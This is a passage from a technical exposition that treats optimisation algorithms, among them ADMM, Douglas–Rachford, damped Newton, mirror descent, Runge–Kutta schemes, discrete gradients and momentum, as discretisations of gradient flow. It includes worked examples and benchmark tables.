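Speth, Green and colleagues (2013), in *Balanced Splitting and Rebalanced Splitting*, met the same problem in simulations of combustion, where one part of the equation describes transport and the other chemical reactions. Their test equation dy/dt = (y + 2) − ¼y⁴ has a steady state at 2. Solving the two halves alternately, each exactly, leads to 1.36 with steps of 0.5 and to 1.82 with steps of 0.1. Their remedy is to add a constant c to one half and subtract it from the other, which leaves the sum unchanged. For gradient flow the halves become

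dx/dt = −∇f(x) + c and dx/dt = −∇g(x) − c

At a minimiser x* of the sum, ∇f(x*) = −∇g(x*). If c equals this common value, x* is a stationary point of each half, so alternating between them leaves x* in place, as a balanced splitting must. Because x* is unknown, the scheme has to estimate c as it runs. The first version computes c from the current point and has a stability problem that depends on the relative size of the two parts. The rebalanced version uses values from earlier substeps and is much more stable.

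França, Robinson and Vidal (2021), in *Gradient flows and proximal splitting methods*, showed that rebalanced splitting with backward Euler on each half is a well-known optimisation method, the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which dates from the 1970s. Write P_f(z) for the proximal step of size η on f from z. One iteration is

u = P_f(x_k + ηc_k)
x_{k+1} = P_g(u − ηc_k)
c_{k+1} = c_k + (x_{k+1} − u)/η

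Textbooks introduce c as a Lagrange multiplier, or dual variable, for the constraint that the two steps should agree. In the flow picture, c is the balancing constant. If the iteration stops moving, the last line gives x_{k+1} = u, and the two proximal steps then imply ∇f(u) = c and ∇g(u) = −c, so ∇f(u) + ∇g(u) = 0. The table compares plain alternation with ADMM on the example with two quadratics, starting from x = 0 and c = 0 with η = 1.

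| Round | Plain, after f | Plain, after g | ADMM, after f | ADMM, after g | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.625 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| 3 | 1.313 | 0.656 | 1 | 0.875 | −0.875 |
| Limit | 1.333 | 0.667 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Douglas–Rachford splitting, which its inventors proposed in the 1950s for the heat equation, gets the right fixed points without an explicit constant. Davis–Yin splitting extends it to a third, smooth loss h:

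u = P_f(z)
v = P_g(2u − z − η∇h(u))
z_new = z + v − u

Because u = z − η∇f(u), the point 2u − z equals u − η∇f(u). The second line is therefore a forward step on f and h from u, followed by a backward step on g. When the iteration stops, v = u, and the gradients of f, g and h at u sum to zero. The minimiser is u, not z. In the example with two quadratics and η = 1, z settles at 0 and u at 1. Leaving out h gives Douglas–Rachford, and leaving out f gives the proximal gradient method.

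Douglas–Rachford and ADMM are the same iteration in different variables. Substituting z = u − ηc_k into ADMM produces Douglas–Rachford with the roles of f and g exchanged. *A note on the equivalence of operator splitting methods* (Moursi and Zinchenko, 2018) surveys such equivalences and gives simplified proofs.

The last of the five methods that França and colleagues treat is Tseng's. It takes a proximal gradient step to a trial point u and then corrects the gradient of f that it used:

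x_{k+1} = u − η(∇f(u) − ∇f(x_k))

If g is zero, Tseng's method is the extragradient method, which converges on the min-max game xy, where gradient descent spirals outwards. The second gradient is less useful for ordinary losses, and in França and colleagues' experiments Tseng's method tended to be slower than the proximal gradient method.

França and colleagues prove that all five methods are first-order integrators of gradient flow that preserve its critical points. When the objective has kinks, they show only that the local error shrinks faster than η. Preserving critical points matters more for optimisation than the order of accuracy, since plain alternation is also a first-order integrator but misses the minimum. They also derive accelerated versions by applying the same splittings to a second-order equation.

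### Linearising the backward step

Splitting does not help if the whole loss is smooth, stiff and without an easy proximal step. One can then approximate the backward step. Let d = x_{k+1} − x_k, and replace the gradient at the next point by its linear approximation:

d = −η∇f(x_k + d) ≈ −η(∇f(x_k) + Hd)

Collecting the terms in d gives (I + ηH)d = −η∇f(x_k), and so

x_{k+1} = x_k − η(I + ηH)^{−1}∇f(x_k)

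Higham (1999), in *Trust Region Algorithms and Timestep Selection*, derives the same formula by applying one Newton iteration to the backward Euler equation, starting from x_k. On a quadratic loss, the linear approximation of the gradient is exact, so the step is the same as backward Euler. On other losses, it requires solving one linear system, while a full backward step would require solving several.

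Along an eigenvector of H with curvature λ, the step multiplies the gradient by η/(1 + ηλ). This factor is close to η, as in gradient descent, when ηλ is much smaller than 1, and close to 1/λ, as in Newton's method, x_{k+1} = x_k − H^{−1}∇f(x_k), when ηλ is much larger than 1. The formula is therefore known as a damped Newton step. A single step can be close to gradient descent in some directions and to Newton's method in others. With η = 0.1, the factor for a curvature of 2,000 is 0.000498, nearly the Newton value of 1/2,000 = 0.0005, and the factor for a curvature of 0.1 is 0.099, nearly the gradient descent value of 0.1.

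The linearised step loses backward Euler's unconditional stability, even on convex losses. Take f(x) = √(1 + x²), which is nearly a straight line far from its minimum at 0, and start at x = 2 with η = 100. Backward Euler moves to 0.02. The linearised step treats the curvature at 2, only 0.089, as constant and lands at −6.99, raising the loss from 2.24 to 7.07.

### Choosing the step, and negative curvature

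Higham's algorithm guards against such steps by adapting η. It compares the drop in the loss with the drop that the second-order expansion at x_k predicts. If the ratio is below ¼, it halves η, and if the ratio is above ¾, it doubles η. If the loss did not fall, it also rejects the step. In the example it rejects the steps with η = 100, 50, 25 and 12.5 and then accepts the one with η = 6.25, which moves x to −1.59 and lowers the loss to 1.87.

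Optimisation researchers had already reached the same algorithm through trust region methods, which minimise the second-order expansion within a ball around x_k because the expansion is reliable only nearby. Higham proves that if H + I/η has no negative eigenvalues, the damped step leads to the minimiser of the expansion within a ball whose radius is the step's length, and that a smaller η gives a shorter step.

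Near a minimum the expansion becomes accurate, so η doubles at every step and the method approaches Newton's method. On ½y² with η = 1, 2, 4 and so on, each step multiplies y by 1/(1 + η), which gives factors of ½, ⅓, ⅕ and so on. Ten steps shrink y by a factor of 1.7 × 10¹⁴, compared with about a thousand at a fixed η = 1. Higham proves this kind of convergence near any minimum with positive curvature, with the k-th step adding about k bits of accuracy.

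If H has a negative eigenvalue λ, the factor η/(1 + ηλ) is larger than η for short steps, so the iterate leaves a ridge faster than it would under gradient descent. At η = 1/|λ| the matrix I + ηH is singular and the step is undefined. For larger η the factor is negative and the step goes uphill along the eigenvector of λ. On the double well ⅜x⁴ − ¾x² at x = 0.1, the curvature is −1.455, so the factor changes sign at η = 0.687. With η = 0.5 the iterate moves to 0.37, towards the minimum at 1. With η = 2 it crosses the ridge to −0.06. A pure Newton step goes to −0.002, almost exactly to the local maximum, because Newton's method solves for a point with zero gradient, which in a region of negative curvature is often a maximum or a saddle.

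Higham's algorithm therefore halves η before each step until the smallest eigenvalue of H + I/η is safely positive. In the example, it would reduce η from 2 to 0.5 and then take the good step. He proves that if the iterates stay in a bounded region and never land exactly on a point with zero gradient, they accumulate at a point with zero gradient and no negative curvature. Such a point is a minimum except in degenerate cases with zero curvature.

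For a loss that is a sum of squares, ½‖e‖² with a vector of errors e, the Levenberg–Marquardt method avoids negative curvature by replacing H with JᵀJ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the errors. JᵀJ has no negative eigenvalues. The damping I/η still needs care. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026), which trains small networks to extract logical rules from them, reports that an earlier implementation had multiplied the damping by the diagonal of JᵀJ. Because the weights started near zero, this diagonal was also nearly zero, so the damping almost vanished and the first steps had a length of about 47. Damping with the identity matrix fixed this. The two versions use different measures of step length, a choice that also exists for the flow.

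### Gradient flow in another geometry

The direction of steepest descent depends on the definition of length. Suppose that a small displacement v from x has length √(vᵀM(x)v), where M(x) is a positive definite matrix that can vary from point to point. Minimising the tangent approximation plus the squared length over 2η gives v = −ηM(x)^{−1}∇f(x), and the flow becomes

dx/dt = −M(x)^{−1}∇f(x)

The loss still falls, at the rate ∇fᵀM^{−1}∇f, and the stationary points are the same as before. If M is the Hessian of some strictly convex function φ, the chain rule turns the equation into

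d∇φ(x)/dt = −∇f(x)

With φ(x) = ½‖x‖², this is ordinary gradient flow. For positive x, the entropy geometry uses φ(x) = x ln x − x, summed over the coordinates. Then ∇φ(x) = ln x and M = 1/x, so the flow is d(ln x)/dt = −∇f(x), or dx/dt = −x∇f(x). For a given gradient, each parameter changes at a rate proportional to its size. It never reaches zero in finite time, so this flow suits probabilities and other positive quantities.

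For a convex loss, Wibisono and Wilson prove a convergence bound for this flow. It uses the Bregman divergence D(a, b) = φ(a) − φ(b) − ∇φ(b)·(a − b), the gap at a between φ and its tangent at b. Along the flow, D(x*, x) changes at the rate ∇f(x)·(x* − x), which convexity bounds by f* − f(x). It follows that t(f(x) − f*) + D(x*, x) never increases, and hence

f(x(t)) − f* ≤ D(x*, x(0))/t

For φ = ½‖x‖², this bound is the familiar ‖x(0) − x*‖²/(2t). We cannot tell from the bound alone which geometry is better, because scaling φ down shrinks the bound only by making the flow follow the same path faster.

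### Two discretisations of one flow

Forward Euler can act on either side of the equivalence. Applied to x, it gives natural gradient descent, which Shun-ichi Amari popularised in 1998 for statistical models:

x_{k+1} = x_k − ηM(x_k)^{−1}∇f(x_k)

Applied to ∇φ(x), it gives mirror descent, which Nemirovsky and Yudin introduced in 1983:

∇φ(x_{k+1}) = ∇φ(x_k) − η∇f(x_k)

In the entropy geometry, the natural gradient step is x_{k+1} = x_k(1 − η∇f(x_k)), and the mirror descent step is x_{k+1} = x_k e^{−η∇f(x_k)}. From x = 1 with gradient 3 and η = 0.5, mirror descent gives e^{−1.5} = 0.223, while natural gradient descent gives −0.5, which is outside the domain x > 0. The flow never leaves this domain. Both methods approximate the same flow, and with η = 0.01 their results are close, at 0.9704 for mirror descent and 0.97 for natural gradient descent.

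Gunasekar, Woodworth and Srebro (2020), in *Mirrorless Mirror Descent*, explain the difference without ∇φ. During a step, natural gradient descent freezes both the gradient and the matrix M at x_k. Mirror descent freezes only the gradient and lets M vary, so it follows

dx/dt = −M(x(t))^{−1}∇f(x_k)

exactly for a time η. To check this, multiply by M = ∇²φ. The left-hand side becomes d∇φ(x)/dt and the right-hand side is constant, so ∇φ(x) moves in a straight line, as in the mirror descent formula.

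On this basis, Gunasekar and colleagues call mirror descent "more faithful" to the geometry. Mirror descent is not always closer to the flow, however, because the error from freezing the gradient can either add to the error from freezing M or cancel it. The table shows one step of size η = 0.5 from x = 1 in the entropy geometry.

| Loss | Exact flow | Mirror descent | Natural gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
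| 3x | 0.223 | 0.223 | −0.5 |
| ½x² | 0.667 | 0.607 | 0.5 |
| ½(x − 2)² | 1.462 | 1.649 | 1.5 |

Mirror descent is exact for a linear loss because the gradient is constant, but natural gradient descent is closer for the third loss. Mirror descent's reliable advantage in this geometry is that it keeps x positive at every step size.

Natural gradient descent takes different steps in different coordinates, although the natural gradient flow is the same in all of them. *The Information Geometry of Mirror Descent* (2013) proves that mirror descent is natural gradient descent in the coordinates y = ∇φ(x). In the entropy example, a natural gradient step on ln x gives x = 0.223 and one on x gives x = −0.5, even though both steps use the same notion of length.

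If the loss f is strictly convex and we choose φ = f, the flow becomes d∇f(x)/dt = −∇f(x), so the gradient shrinks at the same rate in every direction and the stiffness disappears. Natural gradient descent with η = 1 is then Newton's method. Mirror descent with η = 1 sets ∇f(x_{k+1}) = 0 and so reaches the minimum in one step, but computing that step means solving the original problem.

Mirror descent is practical only if ∇φ and its inverse are easy to compute, while natural gradient descent requires solving a linear system with M. For some M, no φ satisfies ∇²φ = M. Gunasekar and colleagues show that such a φ exists exactly when ∂M_ij/∂x_k = ∂M_ik/∂x_j for all i, j and k. The matrix M = I + xxᵀ, which measures lengths on the surface of a paraboloid, fails this test, since ∂M_12/∂x_1 = x_2 but ∂M_11/∂x_2 = 0. Their formulation extends mirror descent to such M by holding the gradient fixed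 during each step while M varies, but each step then requires solving a differential equation.

A change of geometry also combines with forward–backward splitting. Scieur and colleagues show that a forward step on f and a backward step on g, both acting on ∇φ(x), give Nesterov's universal gradient method:

∇φ(x_{k+1}) = ∇φ(x_k) − η∇f(x_k) − η∇g(x_{k+1})

In the entropy geometry with an ℓ1 penalty of weight α, this multiplies each parameter by e^{−η(∇f(x_k) + α)}. The parameters can become very small but never exactly zero, whereas soft-thresholding can set them to zero.

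## Runge–Kutta and other more accurate integrators as optimisers

Forward and backward Euler are first-order schemes, so halving the step only halves the error at a fixed time. Many existing schemes follow the solution curve far more closely. If gradient descent trains poorly because it strays from the flow, a more accurate scheme might train better.

### How a Runge–Kutta step combines gradients

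A Runge–Kutta method evaluates the gradient at several trial points and then takes one step along a weighted average of the results:

x_{k+1} = x_k − η Σ_i b_i∇f(p_i), with p_i = x_k − η Σ_j a_ij∇f(p_j)

The numbers a_ij and b_i define the method. It is explicit if each trial point depends only on gradients at earlier ones.

To find its accuracy, expand the gradient at each trial point around x_k:

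∇f(p_i) = ∇f(x_k) − η(Σ_j a_ij)H∇f(x_k) + terms of order η²

Inserting this into the step gives

x_{k+1} = x_k − η(Σ_i b_i)∇f(x_k) + η²(Σ_ij b_i a_ij)H∇f(x_k) + terms of order η³

The flow itself has the expansion x_k − η∇f(x_k) + ½η²H∇f(x_k). The two agree up to order η² exactly when

Σ_i b_i = 1 and Σ_ij b_i a_ij = ½

The first condition makes the method first-order, and both together make it second-order.

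With two gradients, the general explicit method gives weight 1 − α to the gradient at x_k and weight α to the gradient at x_k − γη∇f(x_k). The second condition becomes αγ = ½. Heun's method takes α = ½ and γ = 1:

p = x_k − η∇f(x_k)
x_{k+1} = x_k − ½η(∇f(x_k) + ∇f(p))

Heun's method takes a trial gradient descent step from x_k, computes the gradient at the new point, then returns to x_k and steps along the negative average of the two gradients. The extragradient method takes the same trial step but uses only the second gradient for the update, so it is first-order accurate, whereas Heun's method is second-order accurate.

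On ½(20x² + y²), one Heun step of size 0.05 from (1, 1) reaches (0.5, 0.95125), while the flow reaches (0.368, 0.95123) in the same time. Along y, Heun's method follows the flow about sixty times as accurately as a gradient descent step of the same size. Along x, gradient descent lands on the minimum, while Heun's method gets only halfway there with two gradient evaluations instead of one.

The most widely used method, classical fourth-order Runge–Kutta or RK4, uses four gradients:

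g₁ = ∇f(x_k), g₂ = ∇f(x_k − ½ηg₁), g₃ = ∇f(x_k − ½ηg₂), g₄ = ∇f(x_k − ηg₃)
x_{k+1} = x_k − (η/6)(g₁ + 2g₂ + 2g₃ + g₄)

Its local error is of order η⁵.

### Higher order barely widens the stable step

The trapezoidal rule uses the same average of slopes as Heun's method, but takes the second slope at the true next point:

x_{k+1} = x_k − ½η(∇f(x_k) + ∇f(x_{k+1}))

It is second-order and implicit. On a quadratic with curvature λ, its amplification factor is (1 − ½ηλ)/(1 + ½ηλ). Heun's method has the factor 1 − ηλ + ½(ηλ)², and RK4 adds the next two terms of the series for e^{−ηλ}, −(ηλ)³/6 and (ηλ)⁴/24. The table compares these factors with the flow's.

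| ηλ | Flow | Forward Euler | Backward Euler | Trapezoidal | Heun | RK4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9048 | 0.9000 | 0.9091 | 0.9048 | 0.9050 | 0.9048 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.135 | −1 | 0.333 | 0 | 1 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.050 | −2 | 0.25 | −0.2 | 2.5 | 1.375 |
| 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | −19 | 0.048 | −0.818 | 181 | 5,514 |

The higher-order schemes are almost exact for short steps, but the explicit ones diverge for long steps, and RK4 diverges faster than gradient descent. Every explicit Runge–Kutta method has this problem, because each step multiplies the error by a polynomial in ηλ, and every non-constant polynomial grows without limit. The largest stable ηλ is 2 for forward Euler and Heun's method, 2.51 for third-order methods with three gradients per step, and 2.79 for RK4. Four gradient descent steps near the stability limit cover a flow time of almost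 8/λ, while one RK4 step, which uses as many gradients, covers at most 2.79/λ.

### Spending gradients on stability

A method with two gradients has the factor 1 − ηλ + αγ(ηλ)². Second-order accuracy requires αγ = ½. With αγ = ⅛ the method is only first-order accurate, but the factor stays between −1 and 1 until ηλ reaches 8, four times the limit for Heun's method.

*Explicit stabilised gradient descent for faster strongly convex optimisation* (Eftekhari, Vandereycken and colleagues, 2018) builds an optimiser on this idea. With s gradients per step, the longest possible stable interval for ηλ has length 2s², and the best polynomial is a Chebyshev polynomial, the same kind that gives Young's step sizes. The method damps this polynomial so that the factor stays well below 1 in size for all curvatures between μ and L. The table shows how many gradients each method needs to shrink the error on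 ½(20x² + y²) a thousandfold. The first three methods use the best constant step, and the last uses a damping parameter of 1.17.

| Method | Step size | Steps | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.095 | 70 | 70 |
| Heun | 0.095 | 73 | 146 |
| RK4 | 0.135 | 52 | 208 |
| Stabilised, four gradients per step | 0.68 | 8 | 32 |

The stabilised method follows the flow badly. In one step it multiplies y by 0.417, while the flow multiplies it by 0.505.

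For large condition numbers κ, the number of gradient evaluations grows like √κ, as *Explicit stabilized implementation of singly diagonally implicit Runge-Kutta methods* (2026) also notes. Eftekhari and colleagues prove their rates for quadratics, with or without a small smooth convex term added. For other strongly convex losses, they rely on experiments, in which their method beat Nesterov's. Stillfjord and Williamson (2022), in *SRKCD*, extend the approach to gradients on random batches. They prove convergence in expectation for essentially all Runge–Kutta methods on strongly convex losses. In their image classification test, the stabilised methods tolerated longer steps than stochastic gradient descent.

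### The 2025 benchmark

Dherin and colleagues knew of only two earlier benchmarks of accurate integrators on neural networks, both of which compared the integrators only with stochastic gradient descent. They took seven image classification tasks with carefully tuned training recipes, replaced the optimiser with plain RK4, and tuned only its step size and the batch size. Each result is the best test accuracy during training, averaged over five runs.

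| Data set | Network | Baseline optimiser | Baseline accuracy (%) | RK4 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected | Adam | 96.64 | 96.88 |
| MNIST | Small convolutional | Momentum | 98.64 | 98.53 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fully connected | Adam | 85.6 | 86.02 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Small convolutional | Momentum | 90.12 | 90.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide residual network | Momentum | 97.10 | 96.78 |
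| CIFAR-100 | Wide residual network | Momentum | 81.89 | 78.81 |
| ImageNet | Vision transformer | NAdamW | 78.5 | 61.2 |

Adam, the most common optimiser in deep learning, averages past gradients and divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its gradients. NAdamW is a variant of Adam. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence.

RK4 matched the baselines on the small tasks, even though it has no memory of past gradients. It fell behind as the tasks grew, and lost by 17 points on ImageNet. The benchmark fixed the number of steps, which favours RK4 because each of its steps uses four gradients. On CIFAR-10 its batches were also four times as large as the baseline's, so it processed 16 times as many images per step and still finished slightly lower. However, the training recipes had been designed for other optimisers, and Dherin and colleagues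 suspect that features such as weight decay, batch normalisation and step-size schedules hurt RK4. They did not test this by removing these features one at a time.

### Which explanations the experiments tested

One of three further problems that Dherin and colleagues discuss is the time per step. RK4 and Adam took nearly the same time per step on MNIST, even with all 60,000 images in one batch. For a residual network on CIFAR-10 with batches of 8,192 images, RK4 took more than twice as long. They attribute this to the gradients no longer fitting in memory at once. The ImageNet runs took about 26 hours with RK4 and 12 with the baseline, but the extra time cannot explain RK4's lower accuracy, because both optimisers took the same number of steps.

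The second is stiffness, which limits explicit schemes of every order. They cite earlier work on networks that solve physical equations, where stiffness accompanied large gaps between the Hessian's eigenvalues. They report no stiffness measurements for the benchmark networks.

The third is that RK4 may follow the flow too closely. The first-order error of gradient descent biases it towards flat regions of the loss, which may help a network do well on new data, and RK4 removes most of that error. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and RK4 had higher test accuracy than Adam with batches of 16 images but lower with all 60,000 images in every batch. They argue that the noise of small batches creates a similar bias towards flat regions. The experiment shows the gap but not its cause, because they did not measure flatness or restore the missing error, and Adam differs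 from RK4 in much more than its order of accuracy.

They then tried three modifications of RK4 on the same two data sets, again with full batches:

- Preconditioning divides each parameter's gradient by √(1 + S), where S is the sum of its past squared gradients. This narrowed the gap to Adam.
- An adaptive step size uses η = c/(1 + ½c(‖H∇f‖/‖∇f‖)^p), with c and p tuned. This RK4 beat Adam on both data sets.
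- Momentum keeps a running average of the RK4 gradients. This also beat Adam on both.

If p = 1 and the gradient points along an eigenvector with curvature λ, the adaptive rule gives ηλ = cλ/(1 + ½cλ), which is always below 2, so the step stays inside the stable interval. In the experiments p was 0.8, so the limit holds only approximately.

Results on CIFAR-10 were similar, but Dherin and colleagues did not try the modifications on ImageNet. These successes also do not show which explanation is right, because each modification changes both the path and the step's stability.

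### Equal numbers of gradients

*Adaptive Runge–Kutta Step Control Buys Training Loss, Not Generalization* (Gogikar, 2026) compares methods given the same number of gradient evaluations. Its main method feeds the averaged gradient of a third-order Runge–Kutta step into Adam. On MNIST, with one hidden layer of 128 units and 4,000 gradient evaluations per run, this method reached 97.26 per cent test accuracy, compared with 97.76 per cent for plain Adam.

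The method also adjusts its step size automatically. Numerical solvers often compute a second-order and a third-order result from the same gradients, treat the difference as an estimate of the local error, and shorten the step when the estimate exceeds a tolerance. In Gogikar's runs, the estimate was always so small that the step went straight to its upper limit and stayed there, and changing the tolerance a hundredfold did not change the results.

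He then repaired the mechanism so that it could reject a bad step and so that it estimated the error of the update it applied. The repaired method reached a training loss of 0.0000025 after 600 gradients, each computed on all 1,024 images, compared with 0.000068 for Adam at its best learning rate. The gain came from the step-size schedule, which starts with short steps and lengthens them. A run that used the final step size throughout ended at a loss of 0.186. Test accuracy was lower than Adam's, at 88.7 per cent against 90.3. Third-order Runge–Kutta without Adam, the only version whose error estimate is mathematically consistent, never matched Adam's training loss. The network and data are small, but the result agrees with the calculation on quadratics, where higher order also did not make up for the extra gradients.

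### Keeping the exact fall of the loss

Accuracy is not the only property of the flow that a scheme can try to reproduce. Along the flow, the loss falls by the integral of the squared speed. A discrete gradient is a continuous function D(x, z) of two points that satisfies

D(x, z)·(z − x) = f(z) − f(x)

and tends to ∇f(x) as z approaches x. One example is the average of the gradient over the straight line from x to z. A discrete-gradient method takes the step x_{k+1} = x_k − ηD(x_k, x_{k+1}). Taking the dot product of the defining equation with the step gives

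f(x_{k+1}) = f(x_k) − ‖x_{k+1} − x_k‖²/η

for every η, whether or not f is convex. The Gonzalez scheme belongs to this family. Another member, the Itoh–Abe method, updates one coordinate at a time and needs only values of the loss, so it works without gradients.

Ehrhardt, Riis and colleagues (2018), in *A geometric integration approach to smooth optimisation*, prove under mild conditions that the implicit equation has a solution for every step size. For the average gradient on a loss whose gradient has Lipschitz constant L, they also prove

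f(x_k) − f(x_{k+1}) ≥ ‖∇f(x_k)‖²/(2/η + ½L²η)

The right-hand side is largest at η = 2/L, where it equals ‖∇f(x_k)‖²/(2L). Gradient descent with step 1/L has the same guarantee using a single gradient, while the discrete-gradient step requires solving an equation. Ehrhardt and colleagues solve it by repeated substitution, moving only a fraction of the way each time, and prove that on convex losses this converges for any η if the fraction is small enough.

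The exact balance also means that long steps barely shrink steep components. In one dimension the defining equation allows only one D, so on a quadratic every discrete-gradient method has the same factor as the Gonzalez scheme and the trapezoidal rule. Hairer and Lubich (2013), in *Energy-diminishing integration of gradient systems*, show that some implicit Runge–Kutta methods lower the loss at every step under a mild limit on the step size. They add that some of these, the Radau IIA methods, can also damp stiff directions, which discrete-gradient methods cannot. *Arbitrary-order functionally fitted energy-diminishing methods for gradient systems* (2018) constructs schemes that both lower the loss and damp stiff directions at any step size.

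*Fourth-Order Energy-Consistent Average Vector Field Discrete Gradient Methods for Dissipative Hamiltonian Systems* (2026) raises the order of accuracy to four while the energy still falls at every step size. Its fourth-order schemes need less computation for a given accuracy than the usual second-order one, which is useful for simulating a physical system but does not imply faster minimisation.

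### Proximal steps from an average of past points

Backward differentiation formulas (BDF) gain accuracy by reusing earlier iterates. The second-order formula, BDF2, fits a parabola through x_{k−1}, x_k and the unknown x_{k+1}, and sets its slope at x_{k+1} equal to −∇f(x_{k+1}). Solving for x_{k+1} gives

x_{k+1} = z − ⅔η∇f(x_{k+1}), with z = (4/3)x_k − (1/3)x_{k−1}

This is a proximal step of size ⅔η from z instead of x_k, so it takes about as much computation as a backward Euler step. On a quadratic, BDF2 is stable at every step size. When ηλ is above ½, each step multiplies the error by 1/√(3 + 2ηλ) in the long run, compared with 1/(1 + ηλ) for backward Euler. BDF2 is faster only when ηλ is below √2. At ηλ = 20, its factor is 0.152 and backward Euler's is 0.048.

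*Proximal Flow Inspired Multi-Step Methods* tests such formulas with approximate proximal steps. In one experiment, which factorised a 100 × 100 matrix by updating the two factors in turn, the second- and third-order formulas converged faster than the one-step method, but the fourth- and fifth-order ones became unstable. In *Follow the flow*, an earlier version of the same work, Huang and Sun (2023) attribute the improvement to a smaller error in approximating gradient flow.

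Another of their examples points to a different cause. Projecting onto two subspaces in turn, over and over, finds a point in their intersection. If each round multiplies the slowest-shrinking part of the error by ¾, starting each round from the BDF2 average z improves that factor to ½. The gain comes from the memory of the previous point, which momentum methods also use. It cannot come from a smaller discretisation error, because projections have no step size.

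Following the gradient flow accurately is therefore a different goal from optimising well. On a quadratic, each step of an accurate scheme multiplies the error in a direction of curvature λ by a factor close to e^{−ηλ}. A good optimiser keeps this factor close to zero for every curvature in the problem, with little computation per step.

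## Momentum: two-step schemes and second-order equations

Momentum methods reuse the previous point, as backward differentiation formulas do, but need only one gradient per step. The oldest is the heavy-ball method, which Boris Polyak proposed in 1964:

x_{k+1} = x_k + β(x_k − x_{k−1}) − η∇f(x_k)

Each step is a gradient descent step plus a fraction β of the previous step. The number β, the momentum, lies between 0 and 1, and 0.9 is a common choice in deep learning. Yurii Nesterov's method of 1983 makes the momentum move first and computes the gradient afterwards:

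y_k = x_k + β(x_k − x_{k−1})
x_{k+1} = y_k − η∇f(y_k)

With β = 0, both methods are gradient descent. With β > 0, each gradient also affects later steps. It moves the iterate by η∇f in the current step, βη∇f in the next, β²η∇f in the one after that, and so on, for a total of η∇f/(1 − β). Where the gradient barely changes, β = 0.9 therefore makes the steps ten times as long. In steep directions the gradient keeps changing sign, and the contributions largely cancel.

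### Two-step schemes for gradient flow

Scieur and colleagues interpret both methods as two-step schemes for plain gradient flow, which compute the next point from the last two points and their gradients. Such a scheme must meet two conditions to approximate the flow.

The first test, consistency, asks whether the local error shrinks faster than the time step. Take three points on the exact flow, a time h apart. A Taylor expansion gives

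x(t + h) − (1 + β)x(t) + βx(t − h) = (1 − β)h x′(t) + terms of order h²

Heavy ball sets the left-hand side equal to −η∇f(x(t)), which is ηx′(t) on the flow. The two sides agree to first order exactly when

h = η/(1 − β)

This is the flow time that one step covers. Nesterov's method covers the same time. *Acceleration Methods* (2021) writes it in terms of the points y_k alone:

y_{k+1} = y_k + β(y_k − y_{k−1}) − η∇f(y_k) − ηβ(∇f(y_k) − ∇f(y_{k−1}))

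The last term is the only difference from heavy ball. It contains the change of the gradient over one step, so it is of order h² and does not affect consistency.

Zero-stability, the other test, concerns errors that the scheme amplifies even when the gradient is zero. On a flat loss, heavy ball reduces to x_{k+1} = (1 + β)x_k − βx_{k−1}, whose solutions are combinations of 1 and β^k. If the two starting points differ by δ, the iterates drift by at most δ/(1 − β), which is harmless. The scheme

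x_{k+1} = 3x_k − 2x_{k−1} + h∇f(x_k)

passes the consistency test, as a Taylor expansion confirms, but on a flat loss its solutions include 2^k. A rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ reaches size 1 after 54 steps. Shortening h makes matters worse, because the scheme then takes more steps to cover the same time. Dahlquist's equivalence theorem states that a consistent scheme with accurate starting points converges to the flow as h → 0 if and only if it is zero-stable.

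### Longer steps in flow time

For a loss with curvatures between μ and λ_max, the usual constants in Nesterov's method are η = 1/λ_max and β = (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1). Then 1 − β = 2/(√κ + 1), and one step covers a flow time of

h = (√κ + 1)/(2λ_max) ≈ 1/(2√(μλ_max))

At κ = 10,000, this is 50 times the step 1/λ_max of gradient descent. Scieur and colleagues attribute the acceleration to this larger step. The loss gap along the flow shrinks like e^{−2μt}, so k steps of gradient descent should multiply it by e^{−2k/κ} and k steps of Nesterov's method by about e^{−k/√κ}. At this κ, a thousandfold reduction takes about 34,500 steps of gradient descent and 690 of Nesterov's method. The estimate for Nesterov's method agrees with the rate he proved, (1 − 1/√κ)^k.

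A gradient descent step of 50/λ_max would multiply the steepest component by −49. Momentum makes such long steps possible because it enlarges the stable interval. On a quadratic, heavy ball is stable for ηλ < 2(1 + β), which in flow time means hλ < 2(1 + β)/(1 − β). For β = 0.9, the limit on hλ is 38, compared with 2 for gradient descent.

With Polyak's constants for quadratics, η = 4/(√λ_max + √μ)² and β = ((√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1))², each step advances gradient-flow time by 1/√(μλ_max), twice as much as with Nesterov's. The table shows how many steps each method needs to bring both x and y from 1 to below 0.001 when minimising ½(20x² + y²).

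| Method | η | β | Flow time per step | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.095 | 0 | 0.095 | 70 |
| Nesterov | 0.05 | 0.635 | 0.137 | 36 |
| Heavy ball | 0.134 | 0.403 | 0.224 | 24 |

The flow-time argument predicts the speed but not the path. After 36 steps, Nesterov's method has covered 4.9 units of flow time, at which point the flow itself is still at y = 0.007. Scieur and colleagues offer the argument as intuition, not a proof. In their simulation on a quadratic, all three methods followed the flow closely once each step covered only 1/λ_max.

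The argument also works for losses that are convex but not strongly convex. For these, Nesterov's momentum grows with the step number k, roughly as 1 − 3/k, so step k covers a flow time of about k/(3L), where L is the gradient's Lipschitz constant, and the first k steps together cover about k²/(6L). Substituting this total for t in the flow's bound ‖x_0 − x*‖²/(2t) gives 3L‖x_0 − x*‖²/k², close to the proved bound of 2L‖x_0 − x*‖²/(k + 1)².

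### Fixed momentum: gradient flow on a faster clock

People who train neural networks usually pick a value of β and keep it whatever the step size. Kovachki and Stuart (2019), in *Continuous Time Analysis of Momentum Methods*, prove that with β fixed, the iterates of both methods stay within a constant times η of the solution of

dx/dt = −∇f(x)/(1 − β), with t = kη

up to any fixed time. This is gradient flow running 1/(1 − β) times as fast, so in the limit of short steps momentum does nothing that a longer gradient descent step would not do.

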